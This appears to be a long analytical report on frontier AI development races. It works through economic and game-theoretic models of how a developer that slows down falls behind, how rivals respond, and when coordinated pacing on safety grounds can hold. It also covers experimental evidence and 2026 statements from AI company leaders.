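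The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would follow. In later models, the outcome depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economic literature to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which derived the conditions under which automation could produce explosive growth. Tom Davidson's 2023 model applied similar ideas to AI, focusing on compute. In these models, full automation alone is not enough for an explosion, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the number of AI researchers. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

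Now let one developer progress 10% more slowly than its rivals did at the same level of capability, without copying them. It follows the same path at nine-tenths of the speed. After t months, it stands where its rivals stood after 0.9t months, so its lag is still s × t. (The lag here is the time since the rivals were at the developer's level. Dividing the gap by their current rate would give a smaller figure, because they are speeding up.)

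Suppose the rivals' capability after t months is 1/(1 − t/24). It doubles in 12 months, then in six more, then in three more, and would become infinite at month 24. The slower developer's capability is 1/(1 − 0.9t/24).

| Month | Rivals' capability | Slower developer's capability | Ratio | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 22 | 12 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
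| 23 | 24 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 23.5 | 48 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

Between months 22 and 23.5 the lag grows by less than five days, while the capability ratio rises from 2.1 to 5.7. The slower developer reaches any level of capability less than three months after its rivals. Whether that delay matters depends on what the rivals can do with their advantage in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in capability and power.

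A very small slowdown can also have a visible effect near the end. At month 23.5, a developer running 1% slow is only a week behind, but its rivals are about 1.5 times as capable. After a two-week pause, the developer would be two weeks behind at both month 12 and month 23.5, but its rivals would go from 1.04 times as capable to about 1.9 times.

Copying helps less in the final months unless it also gets faster. The rivals double their capability between months 23 and 23.5. If a developer needs two months to reproduce a method, its rivals will have doubled their capability several more times by the time it succeeds.

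Full automation also changes the result for a constant diversion of inputs. The lag in that case had a limit only because staff and compute kept growing independently of the developer's own progress. With fixed chips and fully automated research, inputs grow only through that progress. Diverting 20% of them therefore slows the developer by the same fraction at every level of capability, about 11% if λ is 0.5, and the lag grows for as long as the diversion lasts. After two years the lag is 2.5 months, compared with 1.6 months when inputs triple each year independently of progress. If the frontier is also accelerating as in the table, even this modest difference can mean a large gap in capability.

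### Would a shortage of compute stop the explosion?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers would be waiting for results.

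How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. In Redwood's formula it partly can, so making all staff ten times faster without adding compute speeds up research by a factor of 3.5. If researchers needed a fixed amount of compute for every idea, the gain would be zero. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far thought can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

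Even a partial compute limit considerably raises the return to research needed for an explosion. If research effort depends on AI labour with an exponent of 0.55, and experimental compute stays fixed, the return has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1. The central estimate of the return is 1, well below that threshold, but the highest estimate of algorithmic progress gives a return of 2.1, which would still be enough.

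Other limits could turn an explosion into a short burst. Suppose a training process has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI learns to make only one of them more efficient. Even if that stage no longer needed any compute, the whole process would still need half as much as before. Progress would then slow until AI could improve the other stage. Data or human judgement about which experiments to run could limit progress in the same way.

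AI might also become much better at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at other work. A developer that was behind in automated research might then remain competitive in much of the market. The research loop would widen its lag, but the commercial loop would have little effect on it.

If compute does limit research, the size of a developer's chip supply matters more than the quality of its current AI researchers. Two developers whose supplies grow equally fast would stay closer together than in the explosive case, and the lag from a constant diversion would again have a limit. That limit would not hold for a developer that lost revenue and could no longer buy as many chips.

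## What do economic models of innovation races say about a firm that falls behind?

In the lag equations, a slower developer's effort is either fixed or determined by its revenue. But a developer that falls behind also decides how hard to keep trying, and its rivals decide how hard to try to stay ahead. Economists have studied these decisions since the early 1980s with models of patent races, in which the first firm to complete an invention wins a prize and the others get nothing. Depending on the model's assumptions, a follower gives up at once, eases off, or works harder than the leader.

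### How a tiny lead can end a race

In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, asked when a small head start is enough to drive a rival out. In their simplest model, two firms pay the same constant cost c for research. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment, μ, rises with the time it has already spent on the problem. If the patent is worth V, its expected profit per unit of time is:

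μV − c

A firm's expected profit at any given time is negative at first and becomes positive as the firm gains experience. A firm on its own would make money overall, but if two firms both continued until one succeeded, both would expect a loss. A firm that stops cannot return.

Under these assumptions, the firm that starts later drops out immediately, even if it is only a day behind and could still win by luck. If both firms continued, the earlier one would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. The later firm would then have to quit, because its rival never would. It foresees this, so it spends nothing from the start. Economists call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

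The result depends on the follower being unable to overtake. As long as both firms do research, the one with more experience always has the better chance of winning. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that the follower may stay in the race if it can leapfrog, which means becoming the favourite before the race ends.

### A small race worked by hand

A race between two firms, with invented numbers, shows the difference. The first firm to finish a product wins 100, and if both finish together, each gets 50. To finish, a firm needs a research breakthrough and then six months of development, which costs 10 a month. Each firm can see the other's progress.

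Suppose both firms have made the breakthrough and the leader is one month ahead in development. The leader must spend another 50 to finish, and the follower another 60. The follower can at best tie, and only by paying extra to speed up. It would then spend more than 60 to receive 50, so it would lose money. The leader would break even in a tie and make 50 if it stayed ahead, so it has no reason to stop, and the follower gives up.

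Now suppose that neither firm has made the breakthrough. A month of research costs 5. The leader has a 30% chance of succeeding each month and the less experienced follower has a 20% chance. If both succeed in the same month, a coin toss decides which of them starts development first. Whoever starts first can expect the other to give up, so the breakthrough is worth 100 − 60 = 40. In any month, the follower's chance of winning it is:

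0.2 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.17

A month of research therefore earns the follower 0.17 × 40 = 6.8 on average, which is more than the 5 it costs. The follower keeps going, because a single success would put it ahead, and it wins 39% of such races. If research cost 7 a month, the follower would have the same chance of winning if it competed, but it would lose money on average, so it would give up at the start.

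Fudenberg and colleagues found the same range of outcomes in a two-stage race of this kind. Depending on the costs and probabilities, the follower quits at once, quits after a certain time, or continues unless the leader makes an early breakthrough.

### Hidden effort and risky moves

A follower can also overtake if the leader doesn't notice it speeding up. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm learns what its rival did in a period only after the period ends. In each period, a firm can take one step towards the finish or pay more than twice as much to take two. A follower two or more steps behind quits, because it can't draw level before the leader finds out. If the firms are level and close to the finish, both take two steps.

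A follower one step behind can at best catch up within the period, but it doesn't always quit. Near the finish, it sometimes sprints and sometimes drops out, and the leader has to choose its own pace without knowing which. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 10, two steps cost 30, and the leader needs one more step. The follower then sprints 40% of the time and wins 12% of races, though its expected profit is zero. A larger prize makes close rivals compete harder, but a follower two steps behind still quits. The sooner the leader learns what the follower is doing, the closer the follower must be to keep competing. If the leader learns immediately, any lag makes the follower quit.

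*Hail Mary Pass* (2023) adds risky moves to such a contest. A follower that is not far behind stays in the race because a gamble might let it catch up. As the gamble's outcome becomes less variable, the result approaches ε-preemption again. A developer that has fallen slightly behind may therefore have a reason to try an unusual research approach that the leader would consider too risky.

### Do leaders work harder than followers?

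Which firm is ahead depends on more than distance from the finish. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) describes a race in which two firms take turns spending any amount they like on progress, with no luck involved. The firms can differ in how much they value the prize, how patient they are, how efficiently they turn money into progress, and how far they are from the finish. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects its spending only in the first stage, if at all.

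Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, worked out an example in which progress equals spending raised to a power η (eta), which is less than 1. If the two firms, A and B, are equally patient, the boundary between winning and giving up is:

B's distance / A's distance = (value of the prize to B / value of the prize to A)^η

With η = 0.5, a firm that values the prize four times as much as its rival can win even when it is almost twice as far from the finish. A company with a profitable product to protect may value the next invention more than a newcomer does, and so be harder to overtake than its technical position suggests.

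Suppose developer B in the same example makes 10% less progress than A for the same spending but values the prize equally. To win, B must start at least 10% closer to the finish than A. If A is 42 ECI points from the finish, or three years at the frontier's current pace, B needs a lead of 4.2 points, or 3.6 months. In the basic case, a 10% slowdown would use up that same lead in three years, but in the race model B's lead decides the outcome at the start. B wins unopposed if it starts four months ahead and gives up at once if it starts three months ahead. These figures are illustrative.

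Uncertainty makes the outcome less abrupt. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and effort increases as the gap between them narrows. In a related model, these results hold only under certain conditions.

Vickers's thesis includes a similar race with an exact solution. The winner is the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead. A firm's chance of completing a stage at any moment is proportional to its effort, and its cost rises with the square of that effort. The table gives effort relative to that of firms that are level. The last column is calculated from his solution for a winning lead of five stages.

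| Stages ahead | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader completes the next stage first | Leader wins the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 80% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 89% | 99.5% |

The follower never quits completely, but when it is three stages behind, it makes less than 2% of its original effort. The leader also reduces its effort, because the follower poses little threat. So if a developer slows down, its rivals might also slow down once they are comfortably ahead.

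Vickers also solved a race with three stages and a fixed finish. In this race, a leader that has one stage left and is one stage ahead of its rival wins about 80% of the time. Having a close rival can motivate a leader more than being close to the finish. The leader works nearly twice as hard when it has two stages left and is one stage ahead as it does when it has one stage left and is two stages ahead.

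### When does the gap widen, and when does it close?

A patent race ends when someone wins, but firms usually compete for one innovation after another and sell products in the meantime. Vickers modelled this as a series of auctions for better technologies. The winner of each auction gets the best technology available, even if it was behind before. Each firm bids up to the difference between what it would earn by winning and what it would earn by losing.

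Two invented cases show how the outcome depends on the product market. In both, the leader is one step ahead of the laggard and only one auction remains. If the laggard wins, it moves one step ahead. If the leader wins, its lead grows to two steps.

| | Profits with a one-step gap (leader, laggard) | Profits with a two-step gap (leader, laggard) | Most the laggard would bid | Most the leader would bid |
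|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms keep some customers | 6, 4 | 8, 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| The better firm takes the whole market | 3, 0 | 6, 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 6 − 0 = 6 |

In the first case, the laggard outbids the leader because the two firms together earn more when they are close (10) than when they are far apart (9). In the second, the leader wins again and the gap widens. Vickers proved that these patterns continue over a series of innovations: the lead alternates if combined profits are always higher when the gap is smaller, and one firm becomes increasingly dominant if the laggard always earns nothing. Fierce price competition can produce the second pattern, so a market that looks very competitive today may end up with a single strong firm.

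Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, studied two firms whose positions change gradually and partly by chance. They found that the gap between the firms tends to move in the direction that raises their combined payoff, which is their total profit minus the cost of their efforts. The gap may therefore also move towards a position where the firms can make less effort. In their simulations, the pattern of effort and the pattern of market change could also reinforce each other, so that the laggard worked harder than the leader even when every other effect favoured the leader.

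*Competition and Innovation*, a 2005 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, drops the assumption that a laggard can jump straight to the front. In its model, a laggard must match the leader's technology before it can overtake with a later innovation. The laggard can't fall more than one step behind, because it can copy the leader's older technology whenever the leader moves ahead.

In Aghion and colleagues' model, tougher competition makes firms that are level with their rivals innovate more, because they earn little unless they pull ahead. A firm that has fallen behind innovates less, because catching up would earn it only a share of a fiercely contested market. As competition increases from a low level, innovation across the economy therefore first rises and then falls. Aghion and colleagues found this inverted-U pattern in patent data from British companies.

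### Do people race as the models predict?

Experiments suggest that followers are harder to discourage than the theory implies. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model with a multi-stage patent race in which participants chose how much to invest. Under the model, leaders should have invested more than followers, and the race should have become close to a monopoly as the gap widened.

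Neither happened. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and investment mostly did not vary with the size of the gap in the way the theory predicted. As predicted, tied competitors invested more when they were nearer the finish. But participants generally invested more as they made progress, for reasons the model doesn't explain, so even this result may not support it. Zizzo's working paper, also called *Racing with uncertainty*, describes the support for the theory as limited.

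People in an experiment may keep investing because they enjoy competing or dislike giving up. Founders can have the same motives, but a company's investors might be less patient. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the precise predictions about effort than for the claim that an AI company would keep spending however far behind it fell.

### Which assumptions fit AI development?

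The models in which a tiny lead ends the race fit AI poorly. They describe races with a finish line and a prize that only one firm can win, whereas an AI developer can sell each new model and then start work on the next. Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies have kept building AI models while months behind. The closest thing to a finish line would be the point where AI research became self-sustaining. If developers expected a decisive advantage for whichever company got there first, they might behave more like firms in a patent race.

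AI companies earn money during the race, so the models of continuing competition are more relevant, but their predictions differ. OpenAI and Anthropic both have large revenues and are strong at different tasks, and a shortage of chips leaves customers for a company whose model is slightly worse. Under these conditions, a developer just behind the leader has a lot to gain from overtaking, so the lead should alternate. For specialist developers further behind, which earn far less, the outcome may be closer to increasing dominance unless a parent company or patient investors cover the cost.

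Rivals' progress is partly hidden, which also helps a follower. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model of hidden effort, a follower competes only if its lag is no longer than the delay before the leader sees its work. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch. With a delay of that length, the model implies that a developer that starts level with the leader but runs 10% slower would stay in the race for about 14 months. Real developers continue at much longer lags, so hidden progress can't be the main reason they stay. Companies also don't know exactly how far ahead or behind they are. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) adds that uncertainty to models of this kind, with private information that changes as the race goes on.

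AI capability also advances in jumps, as in the two-stage race. Gemini 3 Pro raised the best ECI score by 2.8 points, equal to 2.4 months of progress at the current rate. A developer less than 2.4 months behind could take the lead with a jump of that size. A developer slowed by 10% would take two years to fall that far behind, while one slowed by 50% would take less than five months. Such jumps may be one reason the AI lead has changed hands so often.

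Most of the older race models leave out copying, although Aghion and colleagues included a simple form of it. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) uses a laboratory experiment to study a related idea, absorptive capacity, which is a firm's ability to use knowledge that others have produced. Copying makes it cheaper for AI developers to stay in the race after falling behind, but it also reduces the reward for leading.

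In the lag equation, f is the rate at which an existing lag causes further lag. A follower raises f if it becomes discouraged and cuts its research budget, and lowers f if it responds by working harder. But a developer that slows down for safety may have chosen its pace for reasons unrelated to its chance of winning, so it could keep the slowdown in place even when these models predict that a firm in its position would speed up. A separate group of models deals directly with the trade-off between speed and safety.

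## How do rivals respond when one developer slows down?

A slowdown that every rival matches leaves nobody's lag changed. But rivals may match only part of it, or speed up because they see a chance to take the lead. Let m be the share of the slowdown that they match. If a developer slows by s and its rivals slow by m × s, its slowdown relative to them is:

relative slowdown = 1 − (1 − s) / (1 − m × s)

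The table gives illustrative figures for the relative slowdown and the lag after three years in the basic case, without copying or feedback. A value of −50% means rivals speed up by half as much as the developer slows down.

| Share matched (m) | Relative slowdown, s = 10% | Lag in months | Relative slowdown, s = 50% | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50% | 14% | 5.1 | 60% | 21.6 |
| 0 | 10% | 3.6 | 50% | 18 |
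| 50% | 5% | 1.9 | 33% | 12 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody has measured m for AI companies, but several models of AI races suggest what it depends on. Unlike the older patent-race models, these include the risk that hurrying causes a disaster that also hurts the winner.

### Why close rivals take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

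A team that wins safely gets 1, and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster gives every team 0, so at e = 1, losing to a safe winner is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to set its safety just below the leader's safety minus Δ. It would then win, but only with that lower chance of avoiding disaster. It prefers to let the leader win as long as:

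(1 − e) × leader's safety ≥ leader's safety − Δ

Rearranging gives the highest safety level the leader can afford:

leader's safety = Δ / e

"Racing to the Precipice" models an AI race, including a case where every developer knows the others' capabilities. In that case, the leader's safety level, which is its probability of avoiding disaster, equals its lead divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how bad a developer considers a rival's win, with 1 meaning as bad as a disaster. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the probability of disaster is 80%. Halving the lead raises it to 90%, while halving the enmity instead lowers it to 60%. A leader can therefore use its lead to take precautions, but a leader that has already lost most of its lead has to take more risk to stay ahead.

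The risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with e = 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous here because teams that know they are close cut their precautions. Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a promise that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes. This makes losing matter less, which works like a reduction in enmity (e). If the winner gives away half, and the teams regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to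 0.625. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then maintain a safety level of 0.32.

Each team in these models chooses its safety level once, so a developer that slows down cannot change its mind after seeing what its rivals do.

### When does safe development survive?

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race of W rounds. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Precautions take money and time, so a developer that ignores them is v times as fast and finishes in W/v rounds. The first to finish wins a large prize, B, and every round brings a smaller benefit. A developer that always ignores precautions has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains, and a proportionally lower probability if it ignores them only some of the time.

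Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers that tend to imitate whoever earns the most. Some always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Average payoffs per round, as multiples of B/W, are then approximately:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
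|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | ½ | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)v | ½(1 − p)v |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if ½ is greater than ½(1 − p)v, which means p > 1 − 1/v. But safe play spreads through the population only if it earns more on average against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Adding up the rows gives a stricter condition:

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If precautions slow a developer by a fraction s, then v = 1/(1 − s). The first condition becomes p > s, and the second becomes p > (2 + s)/3. The table shows both conditions for several slowdowns.

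| Slowdown from precautions | Setback risk above which everyone gains if all are safe | Setback risk above which safe play spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 68% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% |
| 33% (v = 1.5) | 33% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% |

Between the two thresholds, developers would all be better off if everyone took precautions, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. For a 10% slowdown, this range runs from 10% to 70%. Reducing the slowdown barely lowers the upper threshold, which stays above two-thirds even for a tiny slowdown, because a slightly faster developer takes the whole prize. With more than two developers, the upper threshold rises further, since one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

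Taking precautions is a much more viable strategy in a long race, where the benefits of each round outweigh the final prize. Copying a rival's last move also works well in a long race, and the chance of being caught ignoring precautions matters more than speed. The race between AI companies resembles a long one because they earn money throughout, unless they expect automated AI research to decide the outcome.

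### What if computing power costs more for everyone?

One way to make rivals slow down together is to raise the price of something they all need. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

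The constants A and B determine how productive the compute is. Safety is the odds of not causing a disaster, and each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The exponent θ describes the safety tax. The higher θ is, the harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29% if θ is 2 and rise by 19% if θ is 0.5. More expensive compute has the reverse effect, so for identical developers it makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If safety work benefits more from cheap compute than performance does, raising compute prices to slow everyone down would increase the risk.

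Cheaper compute for a single developer has less predictable effects. A very large subsidy makes a disaster unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without losing its lead. A modest subsidy may make a disaster more likely. Jensen explains in his summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that a small advantage can be especially bad for safety, since laggards may cut precautions to catch up. Even helping a somewhat more safety-conscious developer can raise the risk this way.

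In both Jensen and colleagues' model and Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals may become less careful if the leader slows down until it is only slightly ahead. Jensen and colleagues solved their model for many sets of values but did not prove that their results hold in general. They also assumed that developers cannot leave the race.

### How much profit does a slower developer give up?

Drew Fudenberg, a co-author of the 1983 paper on patent races, has since studied developers who can keep adjusting their speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe two firms that each choose a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). A firm's capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds. Its profit at any moment is:

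profit of firm i = exp(αA_i − βA_j)

A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose the leader has capability A and the follower is behind by a gap G. Their profits are:

leader = exp(αA − β(A − G)) = exp((α − β)A + βG)

follower = exp(α(A − G) − βA) = exp((α − β)A − αG)

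Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio of their profits:

leader's profit / follower's profit = exp((α + β)G)

With α = 2 and β = 1, values that Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, a gap of 0.1 makes the leader's profit 1.35 times the follower's. A gap of 0.5 makes it 4.5 times, and a gap of 1 makes it 20 times. If one firm races and the other runs slower by a fraction s, the gap after time t is s × t. As this gap grows steadily, the ratio of the leader's profit to the follower's grows exponentially.

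The units of time and capability in this model are arbitrary, so these ratios are not forecasts for AI companies. The model also leaves out the commercial loop described earlier, because a firm in it can still race at full speed when it earns less.

### When will both firms slow down?

Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than the firms' full speed of one. The firms face no risk as long as the more capable one stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster that ends both firms' profits could happen at any moment, and the risk may rise as the more capable firm moves further ahead of safety research. The firms can avoid this risk by pacing, which means staying at that level as it rises at speed g. If g is 0.5, pacing is a 50% slowdown.

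Whether they do so depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing just as unattractive as the actual, possibly rising risk does. Fudenberg and Koh found three regions:

| Effective hazard | Range for α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 0.5 | only racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | racing or pacing |
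| Above (1 − g)α | above 1 | only pacing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this limit, the firms do better by racing, even after accounting for the risk. The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival keeps racing. Slowing down is worthwhile for a while when the hazard exceeds that limit, even if the rival never slows down.

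In the middle region, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, if the firms start level at the safety threshold, pacing together is worth 0.40 times their current profit flow and racing together is worth 0.345 times, so both would prefer to pace. But if a leader that is 0.1 ahead slows down against a rival that always races, it gets 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would get by racing, a loss of 1.5%. A firm that expects its rival to race should therefore race too, although both end up worse off than if both had paced.

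Faster safety research lowers both limits. At g = 0.9 they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms need to slow down by only 10% to stay safe. Firms that care more about future profits are also more willing to slow down, since a disaster would cost them more.

### Why the leader may pause while the follower races

A slowdown can begin with the leader alone. In the pacing equilibrium, a follower always races until it catches up, while the leader may slow down or stop. The danger depends only on the more capable firm, so while the follower is behind, its progress adds no risk and the leader can keep the danger from growing without its help.

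At half speed, a leader that is 0.1 ahead loses its lead after 0.2 units of time, the same L₀ / s as in the basic case. The leader accepts this loss because it expects the follower to slow down once they are level. From then on, they share the market equally and avoid the risk.

A rival that keeps racing after the leader slows down may still be willing to slow down later. It even has a reason to hurry, because the longer it takes to catch up, the more the leader loses by waiting. Its choice after catching up is better evidence of whether it accepts restraint.

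If safety research is too far behind, the leader does not wait, because it would lose too much growth during a long pause and its existing model would stay dangerous throughout. If the gap is smaller, the leader may race a little longer and then stop to let both its rival and safety research catch up.

The result depends on the market having only two firms. A leader that slows down to let one follower catch up could lose its lead to a third developer that does not intend to slow down. The model also leaves out copying, which would help the follower catch up sooner.

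### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

A firm can slow down in response to its rival only if it can see what the rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay between building a model and releasing it. During the delay, a firm can race in secret while its rival paces. If the delay lasts H, the firm gains a lead of (1 − g) × H, which it keeps even if its rival then starts racing too.

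Deeper slowdowns are harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a developer gains more time by cheating. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for six weeks before launch. If two developers had agreed to a 10% slowdown and one secretly worked at full speed for that long, it would gain about four days on the other. With a 50% slowdown, it would gain three weeks.

The firms can tolerate a longer delay when the hazard is higher. With the values used above, and a hazard that is constant above the safety threshold, an illustrative calculation from the formula gives a maximum delay of 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 units at 0.9. If the hazard is above 1, the firms can pace however long the delay is, because cheating no longer benefits them. If it is below 0.5, they can't pace even with a very short delay.

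In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information helps firms keep to a slower pace, because each can check whether its rival has done so and the threat of a renewed race discourages cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model a team uses it to work out how much safety it can sacrifice. Companies could in principle reveal their pace without revealing their methods, though this would also tell rivals how close they are.

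A rival's response also depends on trust. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect each other of being the kind that never stops. With low trust, both race until disaster strikes. With intermediate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

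When rivals trust each other moderately, faster monitoring can make them less likely to stop. A firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first, and if both wait for confirmation, neither stops. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when monitoring is even faster.

### Do people become less careful when they fall behind?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of these ideas on people recruited online. Participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units.

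Unsafe choices increased a participant's own risk of a setback, which cost them all their earnings from the game but applied only if they won or tied. Participants who chose unsafe development in every round faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and those who chose it half the time faced half the maximum.

The researchers found no significant difference in how often people chose unsafe development at a 90% maximum and at a 60% maximum. Their main preregistered hypothesis was that people would choose it less often at 90%. Contrary to the second hypothesis, participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum later.

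The first result fits the imitation model poorly. When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, Han and colleagues' threshold for safe play is 78%, so a maximum of 90% should have produced much more caution than a maximum of 60%. However, the games are not identical, and participants had only a few rounds to learn.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weak. The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants. Among pairs who had both just played safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% in one statistical model (p = 0.048). In a similar model that left out participants' first-round choices, the reduction was about 21% and not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.113). After a participant had played unsafe, being ahead no longer lowered these odds.

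Participants responded more clearly to what their opponents did. When the two players were level and the participant had played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 or 1.9. This effect was significant in both models, though it too came from exploratory analysis. It suggests that visible restraint by one competitor can encourage restraint by another. Companies have boards, investors and customers, so they may respond differently from people playing a short game.

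### One company's restraint and a common rule

Even when rivals respond, they may match only part of the slowdown. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. It gets all the competitive benefit of going faster but considers only its own share of the extra danger.

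When one developer in this model adopts the slower pace that would be best for all three together, its rivals slow down only part of the way (m is between 0 and 100% in the opening table). The developer loses ground, and industry-wide risk falls much less than it would if the same rule applied to everyone.

Gan compares an unrestrained race with a common limit on research. In the main scenario, the takeoff lasts 18 months if developers race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common limit lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4%. Requiring every developer to use 25% of its compute for safety, without limiting speed, lowers this chance only to 54%.

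The 75% figure is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of competition so that racing developers would spend half their compute on research. The calculation shows how the incentives could combine, but it does not estimate how dangerous the real race is.

In Gan's model, it is hard to slow a developer down while its supply of chips grows. Compute doubles every six months, so halving the share spent on capability research delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months, from 18 months to 22.1. By the same formula, a 10% cut delays it by less than three weeks. To delay it to 69 months, developers would have to hold capability research below 0.1% of their compute, which would nearly stop it.

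Publishing everything would be an alternative to a limit. If all developers shared their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the coordinated pace on their own. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private. Rivals abroad would also get the findings.

### What did the companies say and do in 2026?

Public statements from the leading companies fit the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm would slow down if it expected the others to. Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

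In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier development. The signatories were asking for a way to slow down together, which their employers could not provide on their own.

Amodei made a similar case in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The main obstacle, which he had raised in January, was that a company that slows down alone may lose its commercial lead to a rival. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support for pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

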